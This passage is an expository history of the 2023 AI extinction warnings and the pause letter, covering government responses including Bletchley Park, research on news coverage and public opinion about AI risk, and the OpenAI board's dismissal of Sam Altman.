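More than 350 people signed the statement at first. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio among the signatories. The list included 38 people from Google DeepMind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say*, as well as philosophers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. Neither Musk nor any leader from Meta signed. The Center for AI Safety's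 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that staff had verified each signatory by email or personal contact, which spared the organisers the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. A longer text would also have given people more to dispute. Yudkowsky, who had criticized the pause letter as too weak, could sign this one. He told Fast Company that it sounded true both to people who thought the problem was more or less under control and to people who expected AI to kill everyone by default.

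The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would find the fear absurd. If her colleagues share the fear and make the same assumption, nobody speaks. A public list solves that problem because each person can see the others' names and knows that they can see hers. Hendrycks described the list as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced such fears only in private.

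The statement achieved its aim the day it appeared, because it showed that the heads of the leading labs would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Its brevity attracted them but left governments without instructions. Hendrycks said he hoped others would now think about which policies might reduce the risk.

### No lab paused

None of the frontier labs announced the pause that the March letter requested. On 10 May Google said it was training Gemini, a model intended to compete with GPT-4. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered an AI company in Nevada two weeks before the date on it, and in April he described plans for TruthGPT, a rival to ChatGPT.

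Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. In May he told senators that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. If that was accurate, the company came close to doing what the signatories had asked, but it made no public, verifiable commitment, and nothing suggests that the letter changed its schedule.

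Altman, Hassabis and Amodei then signed the May statement and continued developing AI. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that the 22-word statement had even less technical nuance than the letter Altman had criticised, but did not call for a pause. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He supported oversight of future systems without accepting a halt to current ones.

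The labs' refusal helped create more confrontational critics. In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had become worried after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The group wants an international agency and a ban on training the most powerful general systems until developers can guarantee their safety. Its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels that month, attracted only a handful of people.

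### The European Parliament answers

Twelve members of the European Parliament gave the quickest official reply to the pause letter. All were working on the EU's AI legislation, according to The Jerusalem Post. In an open letter in mid-April, they promised rules within the AI Act for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit on AI.

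They mentioned the pause letter directly. Fox News' *How is artificial intelligence affecting kids?* reports that they rejected the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that AI needed political attention. That meets the test of citation, and it came only three weeks after the letter. However, they did not take up the demand for a pause, and the letter had not mentioned a summit. They also gave another reason for acting, which The Next Web quotes as "the recent advent of and widespread public access to powerful AI", meaning ChatGPT and its competitors.

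The drafting history also suggests that the letter had little influence on the EU's AI Act. EU governments had included general-purpose AI in their joint position on the Act in December 2022, and the Parliament's two lead negotiators circulated proposed duties for such models in mid-March 2023, before the letter appeared. The Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models in June, and the final Act has stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At most, the letter gave legislators a stronger public argument for provisions they were already writing.

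Italy took stronger action against a frontier lab in spring 2023 than any other Western government, and it did so without citing extinction risk. At the end of March its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy violations and the lack of age checks. In response, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

### Washington listens to the companies

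On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met Altman, Amodei and the chief executives of Microsoft and Google at the White House, and Biden joined them briefly. Twelve days later Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Roose quotes his warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Altman proposed that the government license the makers of the most capable models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, also testified.

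ChatGPT was the more obvious influence on the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened it by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and a voice-cloning program had read in his voice. He also quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own greatest fear and a danger his voters would recognise.

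Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, announced his plan for AI in April 2023 after months of conversations with experts, so he had probably started before the pause letter. He held nine closed meetings on AI between September and December. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first. Schumer said that everyone present raised a hand when he asked whether the government should regulate AI. One of the later meetings was about catastrophic scenarios. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying her colleagues in private. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded anyone. The meetings led to a roadmap in May 2024 that emphasised research funding and left most of the rules to committees, but Congress passed no general law on frontier AI.

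Of the American government's responses, the executive order that Biden signed on 30 October is the most likely to have been influenced by the warnings. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. These requirements closely resemble the "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power that the signatories had asked for in March. The order also listed evasion of human control among the dangers of such systems, a fear that had rarely appeared in American policy before.

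Yet the order did not mention either the letter or the extinction statement, and academics and some of the labs had also been discussing controls based on computing power. Much of the rest of the order, on discrimination, privacy and workers, continued a set of principles that the White House had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Seven companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 to have outsiders test their models. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, also told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. The warnings may have helped to put loss of control into the order, but no document proves it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

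### Britain and the summit at Bletchley Park

The evidence is better in Britain, where the government changed course within weeks. On 29 March, the day the pause letter made headlines, the government published a white paper that proposed no new law or regulator for AI and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei and discussed dangers including "existential threats". After the extinction statement, he wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He then put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, in charge of a new taskforce on foundation models.

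Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September, in her annual address to the European Parliament. Sunak quoted it in full on 26 October, in a speech that set out his reasons for the summit, though he added that people should not lose sleep over the risk. The American record contains no citation as clear as these.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several labs agreed to let governments test new models before release. Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, and participants commissioned Bengio to lead the scientific report that became the *International AI Safety Report*. None of these steps legally bound any company. Members of PauseAI protested outside, and Meindertsma called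 the declaration a small first step towards the binding treaties he wanted.

ChatGPT had been available for four months when the British government published its white paper, so the change over the next ten weeks must have had other causes too. The warnings, together with GPT-4 and Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role in technology after Brexit, can explain it. The extinction statement probably did not cause the decision to hold a summit by itself, since eight days is very little time to plan one and Sunak had met the heads of the labs before the statement came out. But the statement gave him a respectable, quotable reason to devote the summit to catastrophic risk instead of AI in general.

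In 2015 the same institute, with Musk and many of the same scientists, published a letter about AI, and governments did not act on it. By 2023 officials had used a chatbot that could draft their speeches. Without that experience, the new warnings would probably have had little more effect than the old ones. But concern about ChatGPT could just as easily have led only to rules on privacy, as in Italy, or on jobs and faked voices, which worried Blumenthal. The critics' most likely contribution was to persuade some governments that they should also prepare for a loss of control.

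### Whether the warnings served the companies

The involvement of Altman and the other chief executives produced an objection that has followed extinction warnings ever since. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company benefits when people believe that its product is powerful enough to end the world.
2. It also benefits from regulation that it helps to write and that burdens its competitors.
3. The warning that the executives signed cost them nothing.
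4. Their warnings are therefore a commercial tactic and give the public no reason to believe in the danger.

Critics such as the columnist Brian Merchant saw the warnings as publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes his argument that "apocalyptic doomsaying" is good marketing for an executive like Altman. Investors may well be attracted to a company that seems close to building something so powerful. But fear can also put off customers and invite restrictions, and few industries advertise by saying their products could kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype by arguing that the systems were becoming more capable, whatever one called them. Neither side had data on whether the warnings increased sales or investment.

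The evidence about regulation is firmer. The Los Angeles Times compared the labs with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and gained a say in the rules. Altman asked the Senate to require licences, which established companies can obtain more easily than newcomers. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Altman replied that rules should apply only above a high capability threshold and should leave start-ups and open-source developers alone. That would protect small companies, but not a competitor large enough to approach the threshold. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. He worked for Meta, which gave away its models and had its own commercial reasons to oppose licensing. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, later made a similar accusation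 against Anthropic.

Meyer argued that the May statement made the technology sound more powerful while avoiding anything that could limit the companies' options. The three chief executives' behaviour supports him. They could have signed two warnings within about two months, and they signed only the one that required nothing of them. But Hendrycks had other reasons for keeping the statement short, and most signatories had no AI company to protect, so the executives' choice is evidence about their own motives, not the organisers'. Some critics also suspected the organisers. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. One major donor was Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic and also signed the statement. This is a conflict of interest, but it is far from proof that the labs paid for the campaign.

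The conclusion does not follow, because a person can profit from a true warning, as a company that sells smoke alarms does. Altman had written in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, so he did not invent the fear to promote ChatGPT. His decision to build the technology anyway does not settle whether he was sincere, because a cynic would do the same as someone who believed that a less careful competitor would otherwise build it first.

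The objection has least force against Hinton and Bengio, whose signatures would still need explaining even if Altman's were discounted entirely. Hinton gave up his job at Google, though he was 75 and wealthy from selling his own company to Google, so he risked less than a younger employee would have. Bengio ran an academic institute and had signed the letter that the labs ignored as well as the statement that their leaders endorsed.

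## What studies found about the effect of warnings on news coverage and opinion

The pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came within six months of ChatGPT's release. A researcher who compares coverage or opinion in 2022 with that of late 2023 therefore measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the warnings. Several teams have still measured news coverage from those years. Others have run experiments that showed people a warning and then asked for their views. These experiments can isolate a warning's effect, but participants have usually spent only a few minutes reading it.

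### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles span the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. They report a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract, but their article counts rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold.

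Ryazanov and colleagues used a program to label each sentence about AI with semantic frames, the kinds of situation that words evoke. The word "warning", for instance, evokes a situation with a speaker and a topic. Frames for making a statement rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of all labels after ChatGPT's launch. Frames for leadership, which mostly refer to executives, national leaders and lawmakers, rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that experts and political leaders had become more prominent, though some of the increase in statement frames came from journalists writing that ChatGPT "said" things.

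The share of articles with at least one frame for danger also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warnings increased from 37 instances to 845, and their share of all labels tripled. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was a remedy, or its role was unclear or balanced. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences about unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled.

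The share of AI articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9 per cent. This suggests that journalists had not shifted their focus from present products to distant ones, though they can report a fear of extinction without using the term. The number of articles mentioning AGI still rose from 15 to 100 because there was so much more coverage of AI, so people who read the news in general came across the idea far more often.

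*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Eleven had a long-term or existential risk as a core argument, 31 a concrete short-term risk, and 32 no risk at all. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14. None of the politicians, computer scientists or representatives of non-governmental organisations wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces on long-term risk. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, mostly because of pieces on short-term risks.

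Two of the Swedish articles show that the argument over extinction had begun before the pause letter. On 18 February 2023, a month before the letter, *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, titled (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, had helped to write the second article, so her colleagues classified it. Bruinsma and colleagues studied who supplied the arguments and did not test agenda-setting theory's prediction that readers would come to regard AI as more important.

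João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, journalists described AI's arrival as unavoidable and its course as uncertain, rather than simply hyping it. The researchers call this attitude "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. The extinction statement also mentioned nuclear war, but journalists did not necessarily take the comparison from it, since Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2014.

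Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who wanted to resist it. If he is right, coverage could make the public more afraid of AI without making a pause seem more realistic. A reader who believes nobody can stop AI has little reason to support a letter asking companies to stop.

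### Which risks the press reports

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest survey of coverage. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms mentioned in the articles, and it identified harms in 16,312 of them. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because one article can mention several kinds of risk.

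| Kind of risk | Share of articles describing a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as lost privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk received slightly more attention from right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than from left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), and more in Europe (9.0 per cent) than in North America (6.7 per cent). These differences are too small to mean much, because GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of a hand-checked sample of harms into plainly wrong categories. The collection also leaves out paywalled articles and everything not in English. But such errors can't easily explain the gap between 50.6 and 7.2 per cent. Journalists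 who wrote about the harms of AI wrote mainly about jobs, deception and rights, even in a period that included both of the famous warnings of 2023.

None of these four studies can separate the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles published up to 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, and divided them only at ChatGPT's launch, so their "after" period also includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure. They say their method cannot establish causes, yet they attribute the main trends "almost certainly" to ChatGPT. That is reasonable for the number of articles, which jumped around the launch, four months before the pause letter. The attribution is less certain for the talk of danger, which interviews with people like Hinton may have increased. The Swedish team also marked only ChatGPT's launch on its timeline, and Allaham and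 colleagues combined almost three years of articles into single figures.

A better study would compare coverage day by day around the pause letter's publication. Even then, the letter's effect would be hard to separate from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier.

### A test of seven news items

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested seven articles and videos on 350 people in the United States, 50 for each item. The items came from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN, *Time* and Fox News, and included Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*. Before and after reading or watching, participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

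Every item raised the average estimate, by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and Yudkowsky's essay raised it most. One of the two items that raised it least was also an essay in *Time*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, least for a Fox News video and most for the items from The Economist and CNN. The share of participants who gave AI more prominence among their three events ranged from around 30 per cent for Fox News to 52 per cent for The Economist.

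These are large changes for one article or video, but the test probably exaggerates them. It had no comparison group that read something unrelated. People who see the same question again just after reading an essay on extinction can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and nobody asked the participants again a month later. The Observatory also suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. This may be true, but each outlet's item had different contents and different readers, and with groups of 50, the difference between The Economist's 52 per cent and CNN's 48 per cent is two people.

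Before reading anything, 12.3 per cent of participants in April 2023 named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting, up from 6.9 per cent in a similar test in December 2022, though most still did not name it. The Observatory describes this as growth of 178 per cent, but the rise is 78 per cent. It suggests that news about ChatGPT was responsible, but the April participants answered within weeks of the pause letter, so here too the two possible causes are hard to separate.

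### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics have long claimed that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. The editors of the journal *Nature* made the same complaint in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay that disputes their view, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The distraction argument assumes that more attention to one danger leaves less for another. That could be true of what individuals worry about, what newspapers cover or what governments work on, and each needs separate evidence.

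The best evidence on individuals is from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned one group to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second to read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third to read five about benefits, and a control group to read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

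Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how probable it was within ten years (likelihood), and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences between those two groups. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will appear to succeed by chance, so the last column shows P values adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

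| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
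| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people readier to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result supports the argument that such warnings distract from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not repeat this result, and its estimates were precise enough to make a true fall of more than about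 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In February, the headlines increased concern about what AI could do now, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes people warier of it in general.

People were more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the June experiment, participants rated these harms well above existential risks for capability and likelihood but about equal for impact, which is odd given that existential risks include the end of humanity. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents worry much more about present risks, which fits the likelihood ratings but not the impact ratings.

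Participants read five headlines, which cannot reproduce three years of repeated warnings. By 2024 the control group had also lived through the news of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably heard the message already. The ratings also let participants raise one worry without lowering another, while a voter who must choose one issue, or an official with one budget, has to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

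The evidence on newspapers is weaker but points the same way. In the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues studied, coverage of AI-assisted fraud and abuse grew after ChatGPT's launch, in the same months that the extinction warnings appeared, though nobody can tell whether it would have grown faster without them.

The argument that warnings shift attention away from present harms is more plausible for institutions, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that evidence for such a shift is largely missing. The British summit of 2023 did concentrate on existential risk, but according to the paper, a global meeting naturally takes up global dangers, much as a climate summit puts warming ahead of local air pollution. American state legislatures are another counterexample. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023 and passed 14, according to Hatz,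 Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The laws dealt with matters such as police use of AI, privacy and faked political advertisements.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike worry, these are limited. A research institute that hires an expert on loss of control has one post fewer for an expert on discrimination. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy in 2026, which gave critics an example of the displacement they feared, and one that experiments on newspaper readers could not have detected.

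### Campaigners test their own message

Some of the strongest criticism of extinction warnings as a tactic comes from people who believe them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The four co-authors, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, write that they want the public to demand action on AI, including on extinction risk.

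Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the gravest message fails. First, people avoid and defend themselves against reminders of their own death. Second, they underestimate exponential growth, so accounts of AI rapidly improving itself seem unrealistic. Third, they engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Parents can easily do this when they hear that a chatbot harmed a child, but a machine takeover is hard for anyone to relate to. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both opinion and policy. The researchers reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, while nobody has such memories of superintelligence.

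They also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Charts of search interest usually show searches relative to the highest peak, so a large late peak can make earlier interest look flatter than it was.

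As campaigners, they had good reason to hope that the danger they care most about would move people, which makes the poor result more credible. But they also advise on communication and were arguing for a change of strategy that the test supported. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's because the two teams measured different things, and a headline can make people think extinction is more possible without making them write to their representatives.

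The recommended strategy has its own problems. The campaigners advise using vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", but activists can use such stories to start the availability cascades over minor risks that Kuran and Sunstein criticised. The public's demands also differ from the campaigners' aim. Voters angered by a story about children may obtain age checks on chatbots, which would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect broader measures to follow once AI becomes a prominent political issue, but their message test could not show this.

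### A book talk at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then presented counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely without outside interference.

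About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and their confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, too few to show a trend.

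People who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are already interested in the subject, and this audience's average before the talk was more than three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second, and they may have included those whom Soares had bored or failed to convince. One of the two researchers was the speaker, who was promoting a book. The answers were anonymous, but people may still feel some pressure to agree with someone they have just listened to for an hour.

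The result is nonetheless highly statistically significant, but that does not mean the typical participant changed their answer. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer after the talk, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

1. The average rose by 6.4 points, but nobody moved by 6.4 points. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The smallest possible move was 10 points. The whole increase came from 35 people, whose answers rose by about 16 points on average once the falls are subtracted from the rises.

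2. To test for significance, suppose that the talk had no effect and that each of those 35 people was as likely to go down as up. The chance that 29 or more would go up is then the chance of at least 29 heads in 35 tosses of a coin, about 1 in 17,000. Luck is a very poor explanation, so the talk probably did move people upwards, or at least moved their answers.

3. The 54 people who did not change play no part in that calculation. If another 1,000 people had attended and all given the same answer twice, the chance would still be 1 in 17,000. The average rise would have shrunk to about half a point.

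The talk had an effect, but 61 per cent of the participants gave the same answer as before. The median rose from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70, which makes the change look more general than it was. A few people near the middle of the group can shift the median that far by moving up one range. However, the wide ranges also hide small changes. Someone who went from 42 to 58 per cent would count among the 54 participants whose answer stayed the same.

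The same caution applies to the other experiments. Hoes and Gilardi found an average increase of a quarter of a point, which could mean that everyone became slightly more worried, or that one person in four moved a full point and the rest did not change.

### Voters and local officials

Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the extinction statement itself. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, commissioned the poll. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed. At the book talk, 93 per cent of participants agreed beforehand and 96 per cent afterwards.

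Nobody had asked the question before the statement appeared, so the 70 per cent cannot show that the statement persuaded anyone. It is also easy to agree that preventing something bad should be a priority when not asked what should become less of one. In June 2025 the message-test researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. When respondents had to rank problems, they placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The signatories may have expressed a view that most voters already found reasonable, without changing how those people would vote.

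There is less evidence on decision-makers. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share who expected them to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected them to be positive fell from 37 to 22 per cent.

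The second survey took place in the same weeks as Hinton's interviews and the extinction statement, when the warnings were most prominent, but also half a year after ChatGPT's release. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences. The officials' specific fears suggest that fear of extinction was not the main reason for the change. Across the two surveys, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. Stricter data privacy had the most support of any measure, at 80 per cent, though 72 per cent also wanted rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

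County and town officials have no authority over frontier labs, but they can influence those who do. Seattle's AI guidelines, for example, influenced Washington state law. However, 57 per cent of the officials surveyed thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make such decisions.

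## Departures from OpenAI and the dispute over the right to speak, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Over the next year, the most prominent new critics of the frontier labs were former OpenAI employees and board members.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors had unusual power because they ran a non-profit that controlled the business selling ChatGPT. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On 16 November, four of the six signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever,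 OpenAI's chief scientist.

In the next day's announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The directors said they had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no example, and people online guessed at the reason. One popular theory was that OpenAI had made a frightening technical breakthrough.

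Employees turned against the board within three days. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them all. The letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, complained that despite many requests the directors had "never provided any written evidence". Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Altman returned on 22 November, and only D'Angelo kept his seat among the four directors who had dismissed him.

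Toner gave her first long account six months later, on a podcast. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She denied that any breakthrough had scared them. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already considering removing him.

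More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission went to trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. He sent the board a 52-page memo, and Field reports that Murati had given him screenshots and records of text messages. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others. McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Altman denied this under cross-examination and called himself honest, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides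 with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

The directors' silence hurt them because the employees heard only the other side. McCauley testified that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were reportedly telephoning staff about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati and Sutskever were the two people who might have persuaded the staff, but neither defended the decision for long. Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her own complaints had influenced the board. Murati criticised the board for not following "a process that could be trusted" and for not being transparent, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field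 (2026).

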